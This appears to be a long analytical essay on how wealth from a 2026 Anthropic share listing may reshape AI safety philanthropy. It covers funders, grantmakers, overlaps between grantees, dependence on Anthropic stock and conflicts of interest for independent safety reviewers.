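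The last row matters most. Anthropic will wholly own its fund, a limited liability company, so it will still control any shares it moves there, unlike shares that an employee gives to a donor-advised fund. The fund also avoids the payout and disclosure rules for private foundations. Sarah Wolfolds, who studies nonprofits at Cornell University, told AFP that under Anthropic's arrangement "decision-making stays with the company and transparency is voluntary".

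Anthropic says it chose this form so the fund could switch between kinds of giving, which is a reasonable explanation if it wants to give money directly to displaced workers. It has also promised to report on the fund's activities and not to use the fund's shares for lobbying or political donations. Anthropic would have to hold itself to these promises, whereas the tax authorities would enforce the rules on a foundation.

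Much was still undecided a week after the announcement. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that Anthropic hadn't disclosed who would oversee the fund. On October 26, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Proposes Putting 5% of Shares Into Public Benefit Fund* (2026) still described the recipients and governance as undecided. Anthropic also hasn't explained how the fund would choose between, for example, giving cash to laid-off programmers and funding a vaccine.

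Pillai considers the fund reputation management by a company that expects the public to blame it for unemployment. The timing fits this view, because Anthropic announced the fund a month before its listing and shortly after the Trump administration's attacks on effective altruism. The fund could still do a lot of good even if its purpose is to improve the company's reputation. But if Pillai is right, it will probably prefer benefits that voters notice, and few would notice research on deceptive models.

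### Do outside donors hire the movement's grantmakers?

The first reason to expect this is that grantmakers are in short supply. A donor that wants to spend hundreds of millions on AI safety needs quite a few experienced people, and Coefficient Giving is the obvious place to look for them.

Trefethen's move shows that outside donors will recruit from Coefficient Giving, where he oversaw more than $500 million of grants for science and health. He may also have some influence beyond his own programme, since Zaremba thanks him in the essay on AI resilience, but being thanked for comments is weak evidence.

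Trefethen's new job shows how much an employer's priorities limit the influence of such a hire. The Foundation's first medical focus is Alzheimer's disease, which effective altruists would probably call important but not neglected. Another focus is diseases that kill or disable many people and attract too little funding, which are almost exactly the criteria Coefficient Giving would use. Taylor announced these plans at the same time as Trefethen's appointment, so Trefethen may have had little say in them.

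None of the four donors is a clear case of an outsider putting someone from Coefficient Giving in charge of its AI safety grants. The OpenAI Foundation gave that job to one of OpenAI's founders. Schmidt Sciences works closely with academics and has partners in government, where people also learn to run research competitions. McCaleb's choice of Coman-Hidy fits the theory better, but Coman-Hidy had run a charity that received grants, which isn't the same as making them.

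The donors behind the AI Safety Fund, a joint scheme of more than $10 million that began in late 2023, also went outside the usual grantmakers. According to Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, the backers included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, along with Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences and two long-established American foundations. They first chose the Meridian Institute, a nonprofit that specialises in bringing opposing sides together on public policy, to manage the fund. Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was winding down, less than two years after the fund began.

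Grantmakers with little time rely on people they trust, as Mowshowitz did at SFF. A new programme officer who spent five years at Coefficient Giving will probably phone former colleagues there, and they will recommend groups they already know. Still, a funder that hires a Coefficient Giving alumnus won't necessarily copy its grants. Some people leave an employer because they disagree with it, and a former insider may know exactly which good applicants it turned away.

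Anthropic could face this problem without recruiting from outside, because Karnofsky and Carlsmith, both formerly of Coefficient Giving, already work there and either could advise the Public Benefit Fund. But Anthropic has a political reason to look elsewhere. Olson reports that Taylor Budowich, a former White House official, publicised a line from Dario Amodei's 2010 guest post for GiveWell, in which Amodei judged an adult's death "perhaps 2 or 3 times worse than an infant's death." A fund that might send cash to American workers would be easier to defend if its head had never publicly compared deaths this way.

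The OpenAI Foundation may provide a better test sooner. Its job posting *Program Officer, AI Model Safety* advertised for a grantmaker to join a small team covering issues from cybersecurity to children. On a team that size, the new officer could have a large say in which safety groups are seriously considered. A former Coefficient Giving employee or an academic connected to Schmidt Sciences would be a strong candidate.

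## Shared advisers and shared grantees

Hiring a grantmaker takes months, so many new donors will give to a fund or follow an adviser who already has grants to recommend. If Anthropic's employees mostly choose the advisers who guide Dustin Moskovitz's giving, AI safety groups will have more donors but still have to persuade the same advisers. Donors with different advisers can also fund the same organisations, and published grants show roughly how often this happens.

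### Pooled funds and donor advisers

When Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving, it split its work into funds for causes such as AI safety, global health and animal welfare. Its staff choose each fund's grants. Transformer reports that its website invites people who want to give more than $250,000 a year. Open Philanthropy's *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* had already described supporting other funders as a major change of direction, possible because Good Ventures was close to spending as fast as its founders wanted.

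In early 2026, Coefficient Giving told Transformer about more than $300 million in outside money over a few years, which was for global health and wellbeing. It tells applicants for AI grants that their funding might come from Good Ventures or from any of more than 20 other philanthropists who want to hear its recommendations. Even when one of those other philanthropists provides the money, Coefficient Giving's staff still have to favour the application.

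Longview Philanthropy, which the barrister Natalie Cargill founded in 2018, designs a giving strategy for each major donor and recommends grants. It also runs its own funds, including one for work on whether AI systems could matter morally. According to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, Longview directed more than $60 million in 2025, over twice its 2024 figure. A running total on its website rose from $89 million to $266 million in the first half of 2026. Tallinn and FLI have both helped fund Longview itself.

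| Fund or adviser | Who runs it | Who chooses the grants | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving's AI funds | About 70 staff working on AI safety | Its staff | $1 billion expected in 2026 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 13 staff working on AI safety | Its staff recommend, and donors usually decide | Over $60 million in 2025 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | JueYan Zhang, formerly of the investment firm BlackRock | The fund | $30 million raised in three years |
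| Lightcone Commons | Lightcone Infrastructure | Donors, or evaluators they pick | About $20 million in its first round |
| Transformative AI Fund | EA Funds | A new team | About $1 million to start |

*EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* announced the last and newest of these in August 2026, the same day the team behind the older Long-Term Future Fund said it was closing. The older fund had made more than 820 grants since 2017, totaling just under $35 million, about what Tallinn gave in the 2025 round alone.

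Transformer also names the Astralis Foundation and the Effective Institutions Project as advisers who could attract Anthropic donors. The Effective Institutions Project was itself due $378,000 from Tallinn in 2025, nearly all of it conditional on its raising money elsewhere.

Some funders that look new are familiar organizations with new names. Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss nonprofit that plans to give $100 million this year, used to be called the Center for Emerging Risk Research, which invested in Anthropic in 2021.

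### More payers, same judge

Suppose an adviser ranks ten groups that need $5 million each, and leaves an eleventh off the list because it thinks the group's work is misguided. The adviser's main donor gives $30 million, which funds the top six. A new donor then gives $10 million on the same advice, which funds the seventh and eighth. The eleventh group would get nothing even if many more donors followed this advice.

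The new donor can't change this by paying for the top two groups, because the main donor's money for those groups would move down the list to the seventh and eighth. Having two donors makes all eight groups a little safer, but if the adviser is wrong about the eleventh, nobody corrects the mistake.

An exception arises when the main donor refuses to fund something the adviser likes. In late 2024 lukeprog, a member of Open Philanthropy's AI governance team, wrote in *lukeprog's quick takes* that Good Ventures didn't consider itself the right funder for some right-of-centre policy advocacy. Open Philanthropy regularly recommended such work to other donors instead, so a second donor did widen what got funded, even with the same adviser.

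One commenter estimated that Good Ventures supplied about 95% of the money Open Philanthropy influenced and offered to bet that the share was more than 90%, but allowed that it might be well below that for AI governance. lukeprog rejected the figure, particularly for the governance team. Other donors' share has since grown to about a fifth.

Delegating is a sensible choice for a busy donor. Habryka (2026) estimates in *Lightcone Commons* that a donor who brings a trusted evaluator to a round can finish in two or three hours after an introductory call. The estimate rises to about ten hours for donors who choose among unfamiliar evaluators and about fifty for those who judge the applicants themselves. Fifty extra hours every three months is a lot for an engineer who already works 60 hours a week.

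In a debate on the effective altruism movement's online forum, someone who works with major donors urged charities not to pitch Anthropic staff directly. Any one charity gains by contacting them, but if hundreds do, each has to employ several fundraisers to keep up. Most of the employees this person had talked to wanted a fund manager they could trust, and some had found the pitches stressful. Competition might also tempt charities to disguise what a grant was for. For example, a group that mainly wanted to reduce chickens' suffering could present its project as a way to fight climate change.

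The main objection was that there are too few funds and that the people running them think too much alike. A critic who cares mostly about animals wrote that the AI funds seem to coordinate heavily, and that sending everything through funds would leave power with a few dozen people. The critic preferred something like the FTX Future Fund's regranting programme, which gave many individuals budgets to give away. Others replied that Anthropic's staff have no time to build such a programme, and that it would probably waste a lot of money.

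The complaint about pitching is convincing, but it doesn't mean that all donors should use the existing funds. An employee could give half to a fund and let three knowledgeable friends with different views direct the rest. That would take little more time than using one fund, and at least one of the friends might like the eleventh group.

### How many large grantees the funders share

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) is the best starting point for counting shared grantees because it publishes nearly all of its grants. In its 2025 list, 25 recipients were due at least $500,000. Removing two biosecurity projects and a fertility company leaves 22, nearly all of which work on AI or AI policy. These 22 were due $19.9 million, or 58% of the round. An organisation counts as shared here if a published grant or a disclosure shows that Coefficient Giving or FLI has ever funded it.

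| Recipient | Due from SFF in 2025 | Coefficient Giving | FLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | $1.61 million | Past support | No match |
| Lightcone Infrastructure | $1.31 million | $7.5 million in past grants | No match |
| RAND's technology and security centre | $1.02 million | Funds RAND | No match |
| Tarbell Center for AI Journalism | $0.78 million | Main funder of Transformer, which Tarbell publishes | Grant in 2024 |
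| Centre for the Governance of AI | $0.76 million | $3.4 million in February 2025 | No match |
| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | $0.57 million | $11.5 million over two years | No match |
| Encode | $0.52 million | No match | Grant in 2024 |

At least six of the 22 organisations have therefore had money from Coefficient Giving, and they account for 30% of the dollars. The figure for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy comes from Longterm Wiki's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy*, which reproduces the grant announcement. Counting grants to sister charities would add the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, because Open Philanthropy's *AI Standards Lab* page also records $1.87 million for its sister charity. The total would then be seven organisations and 34% of the dollars. FLI shares only two of the 22 grantees, which account for 7% of the dollars.

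These are minimums, and the true overlap with Coefficient Giving is almost certainly higher, because this count draws on only some of its more than 2,600 grants. An organisation with no match may still have received a grant. The rule also counts old grants. Without MIRI and Lightcone, whose matches are historical, the overlap drops to four organisations and 16%.

Starting from Open Philanthropy's grants avoids some of this problem. Its *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* lists 25 grants to 20 recipients from around early 2025. Five of the 20 also appear in SFF's 2025 round: the Centre for the Governance of AI, Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, Timaeus, MATS and SecureBio. These five received $11.1 million, or 40% of the $27.9 million in grants with stated amounts. Two more, Global Shield and Good Ancestors Policy, had received money from Tallinn in 2024, and including them raises the share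 to half. However, the list covers only a short period, and one $5.4 million grant to Oxford makes up nearly a fifth of the total.

About a quarter to a third of the recipients overlap on this second count, including some of the largest. But Coefficient Giving's list also has many university researchers whom SFF didn't fund. The two biggest AI recipients in SFF's round, the AI Futures Project and the AI Policy Institute, had no match on the first count.

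FLI differs more from both. FLI's *2024 Grants* and *2025 Grants* together highlight 13 organisations, and only Encode, Tarbell and the Foresight Institute were also in SFF's 2025 round. The 2025 recipients include a faith-based initiative in Utah, an institute that studies marriage and family life, and HITRECORD, which makes film and television. FLI made many other grants through open competitions, and including them could change this comparison. In 2024 it also joined Tallinn in a separate SFF round on computer chips with built-in safeguards.

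### Good Ventures withdraws

Good Ventures announced in 2024 that it would stop funding several areas, which together made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking. It said that it, rather than Open Philanthropy's staff, had made the decision, and that it wasn't judging the value of the work. It hoped other donors would take over.

The statement didn't list the areas. Participants in *An update from Good Ventures*, a forum discussion of the decision, identified wild animal and invertebrate welfare and research on digital minds. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, said the rationalist community had lost support too.

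Moskovitz joined the discussion and explained that every unusual grant used up his attention, energy and political influence as well as money, and that he felt responsible for what grantees did. He objected to people calling this a worry about "PR", a term he thought too narrow. The rationalists were willing to judge each of a person's ideas separately, however offensive the others might be, and this had begun to seem to him like a purity test. "I don't want to be responsible for that community anymore", he wrote, even if supporting it did more good than harm on average.

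He also wrote that he didn't sufficiently trust Open Philanthropy's judgement. According to Habryka, most of its AI safety staff still thought LessWrong was well worth funding. In this case the donor overruled the staff, so the views of Coefficient Giving's staff aren't always a reliable guide to what it can fund.

### What happened to Lightcone

Besides LessWrong, Lightcone runs Lighthaven, a conference venue in Berkeley that it converted from a $16.5 million hotel property with about $6 million of renovation. Open Philanthropy had been one of Lightcone's three main funders. Its *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support* records $4.5 million over two years, and *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support (2023)* records another $2.96 million over two more. The second grant included $370,000 as an "exit grant" for everything except LessWrong and exploratory work on new projects, so Open Philanthropy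 had begun to pull back before Good Ventures' announcement.

The other two main funders were the FTX Future Fund and SFF. After FTX's collapse, Lightcone returned about half of what it had received from the Future Fund and spent another 15% on lawyers. That left Tallinn's money, through SFF. In *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, a fundraising appeal from late 2024, Habryka wrote that about half of SFF's recommenders usually had to stay out of decisions on Lightcone because they were friends with its staff. Tallinn and a related organisation had also provided $1.7 million towards the settlement with FTX, partly as an advance. To recover the advance, Tallinn would hold back half of whatever SFF recommended for Lightcone, up to $1.29 million.

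Habryka estimated very roughly that Lightcone could count on a sixth of its 2022 funding. It had about $200,000 in the bank and expected to spend $3 million over the next year. It had got through 2023 partly because Vitalik Buterin and Jed McCaleb gave $1 million each.

In 2025, SFF recommended $1.31 million for Lightcone, not far below the roughly $1.5 million a year that Open Philanthropy's last grants had provided. But $500,000 of it was a matching pledge that paid 25 cents for each dollar from other donors, so Lightcone had to raise $2 million to collect it all. If the deduction for the settlement still applied, Lightcone would have received even less. SFF also recommended $1.2 million for four projects that used Lightcone as their host charity, though that money wasn't for Lightcone's own work.

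Tallinn's money therefore helped Lightcone survive the loss of its largest living funder, but didn't replace everything it had lost. Lightcone's spending had fallen from about $8 million a year to $3 million. It might have closed without donors who disagreed with Moskovitz, and a donor who funded only groups Good Ventures approved would not have helped.

Habryka accused Open Philanthropy of making this harder. He said its staff had discouraged him for years from working on SFF's software and on Lightspeed Grants, both of which he had hoped would bring in more funders. Another participant answered that Tallinn was the natural person to fund SFF, and that Open Philanthropy's money would only have made SFF less independent. Moskovitz said he was sorry to hear about the discouragement and accepted "a good deal of responsibility" for the lost time and energy.

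Good Ventures has since reversed some of the withdrawal, and by October 2025 it was willing to consider research on digital minds again, along with a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work. In July 2026 Habryka listed Moskovitz as a tentative funder of Lightcone Commons' first round, with about $5 million. Tallinn's $10 million was conditional on others matching it. The confirmed evaluators included Yudkowsky, Mowshowitz and Nate Soares of MIRI. If Moskovitz followed any of them, he would be an established donor using a new evaluator, which is rarer than a new donor using an established evaluator and probably more useful.

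### Shared circles or a small field?

Donors may fund the same organisations because they have the same friends, or because there are few good organisations and any careful donor would find them.

The field is small, and SFF funded nearly 90 of the roughly 120 applications its recommenders considered in 2025. A funder that accepts three-quarters of its applicants will share grantees with almost any other funder in the field, so counting shared grantees can't show much about friendship between funders.

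Who chose each grant is more informative. The three outsiders on SFF's Fairness Track directed about a quarter of their money to the Centre for the Governance of AI and Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, both among the four largest recipients on Open Philanthropy's early 2025 list. SFF's Main Track gave neither of them anything, perhaps because its members expected Open Philanthropy to pay. The overlap between the outsiders' choices and Open Philanthropy's is hard to attribute to friendship, since both institutes do academic work on AI policy that a philosopher or a policy researcher could find and assess without an introduction.

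Tallinn, Buterin and McCaleb have each funded both MIRI and Lightcone. A careful donor with no personal connections might find MIRI through Yudkowsky's writing, but would be much less likely to choose Lightcone, which runs a web forum and a conference venue in Berkeley. Friendships also led to recusals at SFF, which are direct evidence of how close these circles are, although the recusals reduced Lightcone's grants.

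Habryka went further in his argument with Moskovitz, claiming that Tallinn, Buterin and McCaleb had come to fund this kind of work largely because of places like LessWrong, MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Open Philanthropy had at times supported. Moskovitz thought the three would probably have got involved without Open Philanthropy. He is probably right about Tallinn, who was worried about AI before Open Philanthropy existed. But Habryka is right about the institutions, since all three men had early ties to Yudkowsky, MIRI or LessWrong.

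FLI is a useful check on both explanations. Tallinn helps to govern it, yet its highlighted grants have little in common with his, so sharing a director doesn't make two funders choose alike. FLI has also looked hard for ways to reduce the risks from AI, and it chose to fund a film company and a family institute, so careful donors don't all choose the same organisations. Their choices depend on what they think would help, and FLI puts much more weight on public opinion.

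Funding the same governance institute as Coefficient Giving is therefore weak evidence that a donor belongs to its circle. Tallinn, Buterin and McCaleb's shared support for MIRI and Lightcone is better evidence of a shared circle, but that circle is rationalist, and Moskovitz had deliberately stopped funding part of it.

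## Dependence on Anthropic stock and its effect on what gets funded

Moskovitz and Tallinn disagree about whether the rationalist community deserves their money, but both bought Anthropic shares in 2021. The company's cofounders and employees have promised far more of the same stock to charity. A fall in Anthropic's share price would therefore leave several apparently separate donors with less to give at once. These donors may also be reluctant to fund people who want to stop Anthropic from building its next model.

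### Who holds the shares

Moskovitz and Tuna no longer own their Anthropic stake personally. The couple's spokesman, Mike Levine, said they moved it to a nonprofit in early 2025 so that they wouldn't profit from selling it, according to a New York Times article quoted in *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Matrice Jacobine, 2026). Levine declined to name the nonprofit. The stake would now be worth billions of dollars.

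The transfer gives Moskovitz and Tuna less personal reason to want Anthropic's shares to rise. But if the nonprofit still holds the shares, its future grants depend on their price. Outsiders can't tell whether the nonprofit funds AI safety or whether it takes advice from Coefficient Giving.

| Donor | Anthropic shares behind the giving | Other money |
|---|---|---|
| Cofounders | About 7.5% of the company | Little of comparable size |
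| Employees, with the match | 4% to 5% of the company | Salaries and earlier share sales |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | 5% of the company at first | None announced |
| Tallinn | Most of a fortune of about $18 billion | Smaller startup investments |
| Moskovitz and Tuna | Unknown amount, in an unnamed nonprofit | Roughly $10 billion |
| Future of Life Institute | None known | Mostly the Lightcone Foundation's investments |
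| McCaleb | None known | Proceeds of cryptocurrency he has sold |

The $10 billion figure for Moskovitz and Tuna is approximate. In March, Transformer put the Anthropic cofounders' pledge at $37.8 billion, or nearly four times Moskovitz's estimated wealth. If the $10 billion figure is about right, Coefficient Giving depends less on Anthropic than Tallinn does, although he is the best-known alternative to Coefficient Giving.

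Eric Schmidt, who also invested in Anthropic in 2021, has most of his wealth in Google shares. *With Anthropic's IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad* (Shultz, 2026) lists Google among Anthropic's largest private investors, so Schmidt is exposed to Anthropic both directly and through Google, though Google's value depends on much besides Anthropic.

Cameron Meyer Shorb of the Wild Animal Initiative told Pollard that effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder, but adding donors won't protect a charity much if they all own the same stock.

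### How much of Anthropic might pay for AI safety

A 2026 LessWrong post estimates what share of Anthropic's stock will eventually fund good AI safety work. It divides the company's owners into three groups.

| Owners | Share of the company | Part spent well on AI safety | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cofounders | 10% | 17% | 1.7% |
| Staff | 24% | 14% | 3.4% |
| Investors | 65% | 70% of the 5% that AI safety philanthropists own | 2.3% |

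The total is about 7.3%, and the author settles on 7%. At the $1.5 trillion listing valuation, 7.3% of Anthropic is worth $110 billion, nearly seventy times what the author expects philanthropists to give AI safety nonprofits in 2026.

The author calls these "quick guesses" and tells readers not to defer to them. "Spent well" also means spent on work the author approves of. The cofounders have pledged 80% of their shares, so if the 17% guess is right, only about a fifth of the pledge will go to such work.

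Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*, reports that employees held about 1.8 billion stock options and over 1.1 billion other stock awards. Together these make up about 16% of the company if it has 18 billion shares, as a $1.5 trillion valuation implies. But Cameron also reports that the company was worth $1.27 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, which implies only 13 billion shares and would raise the percentage to 22%. Neither percentage seems to include shares that employees already own outright, so the earlier figure of 24% may be roughly right.

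The guess about staff pledges looks much too high. The author assumed that staff had pledged 65% of their stock, or nearly 16% of the company. TechCrunch's November estimate, even with Anthropic's match, is between 4% and 5% of the company. If the same proportion of this smaller amount goes to good AI safety work, the staff's contribution falls from 3.4% of the company to about 1%. TechCrunch may have missed gifts outside the matching programme, but those would have to be enormous to close the gap.

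The investor guess may also be too high. It implies that AI safety philanthropists own about $49 billion of Anthropic at the listing price. Tallinn accounts for at most about $18 billion of that, so the unnamed nonprofit and a few smaller investors would need to own the other $31 billion.

The table below changes one input at a time, then shows what a one-third fall in the share price would do.

| Change to the estimate | Share of Anthropic | Value at $83 a share | Value after a one-third fall |
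|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.3% | $110 billion | $73 billion |
| Cofounders spend 5% well, not 17% | 6.1% | $92 billion | $61 billion |
| Cofounders spend 40% well | 9.6% | $145 billion | $96 billion |
| Staff own 16% of the company, not 24% | 6.2% | $93 billion | $62 billion |
| Staff pledges match TechCrunch's estimate | 4.9% | $74 billion | $49 billion |
| Philanthropists own 2% of investors' shares, not 5% | 6.0% | $90 billion | $60 billion |

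The total depends most on the cofounders' choices and the size of the staff pledges. If the cofounders spend only 5% well and the last two changes are also right, the total drops to about 2.4% of the company, or $36 billion. That is still more than twenty times this year's philanthropy for AI safety.

### What a fall of one third would do

Inquisitr's *Anthropic shares drop below $83 IPO price in 13% sell-off* (2026) reported on November 24, less than a week after trading began, that Anthropic's shares had already fallen 34% from their peak of $115. The cause of that day's drop was unclear.

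Even the latest price is uncertain. EconoTimes gave $119.68 for December 3, but its *Anthropic’s ANT Falls More Than 2% in Dec. 7 Overnight Trading* (2026) reports a December 4 close of $91.88, up 11%. The previous close would then be about $83, so one of these figures is wrong unless the shares lost nearly a third of their value within hours on December 3. At $91.88, the cofounders' pledge is worth about $124 billion, not $161 billion.

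A one-third fall from the listing price would remove $37 billion from the unchanged estimate, more than four times everything Coefficient Giving has directed since 2014. The effect on AI safety groups is less clear. The LessWrong author thinks that funding all the nonprofits until superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) would cost only about $7 billion in today's money. If so, the remaining $73 billion would be more than enough.

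But the $7 billion figure assumes that the nonprofits' spending grows 1.6-fold a year while the money set aside for them doubles every year. Very few investors sustain that rate of return for long. With a 20% annual return, the same calculation gives about $17 billion for five years of funding and $87 billion for ten. In the ten-year case, a fall of one third would leave too little money.

Other donors have also started to plan around Anthropic's money, which makes the dependence worse. Jeff Kaufman, who directs SecureBio Detection, argued in December 2025 that small donors should give sooner. For example, a charity might expect $1 million from other people this year and $10 million next year. If a donor has already given it $100,000 this year, giving another $100,000 now adds 9% to this year's funding, but saving that money for next year adds only 1% to next year's. Transformer reports that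 Kaufman planned to apply this reasoning to his own donations.

Coefficient Giving is speeding up too. In July 2026 it raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion, partly because it expected much more money for such work in future. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, said it wanted to "spend faster in response to these trends", according to Pollard. This makes sense if the Anthropic money arrives, but if it doesn't, even donors with no Anthropic shares will have spent some of the savings that could have helped charities through the shortage.

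The simplest remedy is to sell the shares. According to a guess in another LessWrong post, from early 2026, well over half of the longtermist community's wealth was in Anthropic shares. At the time, contracts generally stopped employees and investors from selling their shares or borrowing against them. Once the lock-up ends, most of them can sell. Donor-advised funds pay no tax when they sell, so any that still hold mostly Anthropic shares a year later will have chosen to.

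Some donors will choose to wait because they expect the shares to rise. The person who made the 7% estimate also expects them to do extremely well, but still recommends selling most of them. Other AI investments might do about as well. A donation may also achieve more if Anthropic fails, because other donors will have less money and safety work may need funding more, but a donor who holds only Anthropic shares will then have the least to give.

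### Would Anthropic's shareholders pay for a pause?

Holly Elmore accused Coefficient Giving of refusing PauseAI US money to protect Anthropic. Many people now claim more broadly that donors who got rich from an AI company won't pay for campaigns to stop it. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum predicted that they would be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them". Transformer likewise expects little of the money to reach PauseAI or MIRI, though it expects just as little to reach groups that want AI companies left alone.

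Financial self-interest is a weak explanation for any one employee's grants. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a $1 million grant to a pause campaign raises the chance of a moratorium by one in 100,000, and that a moratorium would halve Anthropic's share price. The grant would reduce the expected value of an employee's $20 million of stock by $100, and of a cofounder's $20 billion by $100,000. Anthropic's shareholders as a group would lose $7.5 million in expected value. So self-interest could easily keep the company's own Public Benefit Fund from making such a grant, but an employee with a donor-advised fund would hardly notice the loss.

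The donors' beliefs are probably more important. In a discussion of the 7% estimate, one reader, who considers a pause the most important thing to work on, initially argued that Anthropic's shareholders overwhelmingly think speeding up AI is good. Someone replied that Anthropic's leaders want the world to be able to slow or pause AI, and expect the company to do so if its rivals verifiably did the same. The first reader accepted that the wording wasn't quite right, but still concluded that Anthropic's big donors will mostly fund technical research, including work that AI companies would have done anyway, because they are more optimistic about getting through safely without a pause.

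Who chooses to work at Anthropic could affect what its staff fund, even if everyone acts in good faith. Most people who think Anthropic's work should stop wouldn't have joined, and employees who come to think so may leave. Those who stay will tend to see technical research as the best use of their money, and would probably do so even if their shares were worthless.

Tallinn is the clearest exception, since he funds MIRI and wants a moratorium on training new models. Moskovitz also told the New York Times that "Anthropic and everyone else on the frontier should slow down and stop racing." But both men made their first fortunes elsewhere, and neither has to face colleagues at Anthropic. They show that a person can own a large stake in the company and still criticise it, but they are weaker evidence about whether its employees would.

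Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also called for a slowdown. Huo (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down*, reported in September that he and OpenAI's Sam Altman had both urged caution. On the day Anthropic went public, Amodei compared AI progress to a car that used to go 60 miles per hour and can now go 200, according to Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*. He suggested driving at 90 and using the spare capacity to build the model carefully. That is still 50% faster than before, so it won't reassure people who want AI development to stop. Nate Soares of MIRI has complained that AI companies put less effort into rallying the world to stop the race than Wikipedia puts into asking readers for $2.

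There is a lot of work between technical research and a campaign for an immediate halt, and Anthropic's donors could plausibly fund some of it, such as technology for checking whether a rival has stopped training a model. Anthropic wants such checks before it will pause, and most people who want a treaty would need them too. The company has also given $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safety regulation. Even if PauseAI's supporters are right that nobody at Anthropic will pay for protests outside its headquarters, the company's staff might pay for research that would make a pause easier to agree on.

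### Gifts to the people who check Anthropic

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out how the company will manage the risks of its models. A February 2026 update recommends that large AI companies have independent bodies review their safety claims, and requires that these reviewers have no financial interest in Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the update, pointed out that Anthropic's employees "could be a major source of donations" for the nonprofits best placed to do the reviewing, which complicates this requirement.

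A reviewing organization could own no Anthropic shares but receive half its budget from people who do. Even if none of these donors made threats, its director would know that a harsh report on Anthropic might upset the people who fund its staff.

Transformer asked or looked up how several organisations handled such gifts in March 2026.

| Organisation | What it does | Policy on money from AI companies and their staff |
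|---|---|---|
| METR | Tests AI models for dangerous abilities | Refuses money from AI companies, their executives and people it works with directly on major risk decisions |
| Epoch AI | Tracks AI progress | Accepts money from large AI companies |
| Tarbell Center for AI Journalism | Publishes Transformer and supports other AI reporting | Refuses money from frontier AI companies and currently from their employees |
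| Center for AI Safety, FAR AI, MIRI | Safety research and advocacy | No published policy on gifts from AI company employees |

METR added that it usually works under much tighter limits than its policy requires and has turned down donations to protect its impartiality. This practice matters because the policy doesn't clearly exclude donations from an ordinary Anthropic engineer who has never dealt with METR. Tarbell's rule is simpler and stricter. MIRI's lack of a published policy may not cause much trouble, since it campaigns openly for a halt and Anthropic is unlikely to hire it as a reviewer.

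These rules can't easily catch indirect gifts. An employee could give anonymously through a donor-advised fund, or pay into a pooled fund whose managers then make the grant. A reviewer that refuses money from Anthropic employees also has to find other funding. The most likely source is Coefficient Giving, whose main donors gave their own Anthropic shares to a nonprofit they won't name. That is a much weaker link to Anthropic than a cheque from one of its executives, but it shows how hard it is to find large amounts of AI safety money with no link to the company.

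Stanford philosopher Leif Wenar told Transformer that paying people to hold you accountable always carries risks. He doubts that AI companies will resist competitive pressure without industry-wide rules. A government could collect a levy from all AI companies and give the money to reviewers. This would avoid the problem of reviewers feeling grateful to the companies that fund them, although companies could lobby the government instead.

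Reviewers also have reputations to protect. The forum commenter who expected donors to avoid harming the source of their wealth warned that critics could portray groups that took the money as "a lobbying arm of Anthropic equity holders". Critics could do so even if the money never changed any findings.

### Former allies

Donors and critics from the same community don't always stay on good terms. Nolan reported in November that several prominent AI safety figures had openly broken with Anthropic in the months before its listing. "Anthropic is absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community", Steven Adler told her. Adler used to work at OpenAI and co-founded Guidelight AI Standards, which sets safety benchmarks for AI companies, so someone like him might be asked to judge Anthropic. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from the company in September, wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI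 were both "gambling with our lives", according to Huamani.

Anthropic told Nolan that it wants to start a "race to the top on safety", in which companies compete to be the most careful, and that it remains true to its vision. Some of Nolan's evidence about the company's culture comes from three unnamed former employees and two other people who know the company. Former employees may be unhappier than those who stayed, and Nolan doesn't estimate how many researchers agree with Adler. However, the public criticism and the protest on the day of the listing are on the record.

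The AI safety community has split like this before. Anthropic's founders started the company because they thought OpenAI's leaders weren't taking safety seriously enough and couldn't be trusted with the technology, though Nolan's sources say personal conflict also played a part. Moskovitz donated to OpenAI early on but fell out with its leaders as it became more of a business. Past attendance at the same conferences is therefore a poor guide to whether two people agree today.

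The new split could either reduce or increase donations to Anthropic's critics. An Anthropic engineer is less likely to fund a group whose members say Anthropic may kill everyone, even if he thinks some of the group's work is good. But people who leave the company in protest keep their vested shares, and they may be the most willing to fund its critics. Nobody has published how much stock these former employees own. If people who are still happy at Anthropic own most of the employee-held stock, the split will make the critics more independent but poorer.

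### Is the money welcome?

Émile Torres thinks the money is dangerous wherever it goes within effective altruism. In *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, Torres (2026) calls Anthropic "basically an EA organization" and expects its IPO to send billions of dollars to the movement. Torres's best argument concerns earning to give, the idea that someone can do more good by taking a highly paid job, even at a morally dubious firm, and donating the income. Bankman-Fried followed this advice. An Anthropic researcher who fears the technology but gives away the profits could reason the same way, and the size of the donation might make it easier not to ask whether the job is doing harm. Torres also describes how insiders spend when money is plentiful, citing the $18.5 million that a leading effective altruist charity paid for an Oxfordshire mansion to hold events.

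The earning-to-give argument is serious, but it works only if Anthropic's research does more harm than a less careful rival would do in its place. Adler and the company disagree about whether it does. The comparison with Bankman-Fried is also unfair to employees who earned their shares honestly. Four of the seven cofounders have little or no documented connection to effective altruism, so calling the company an effective altruist organisation assumes a lot about where their money will go.

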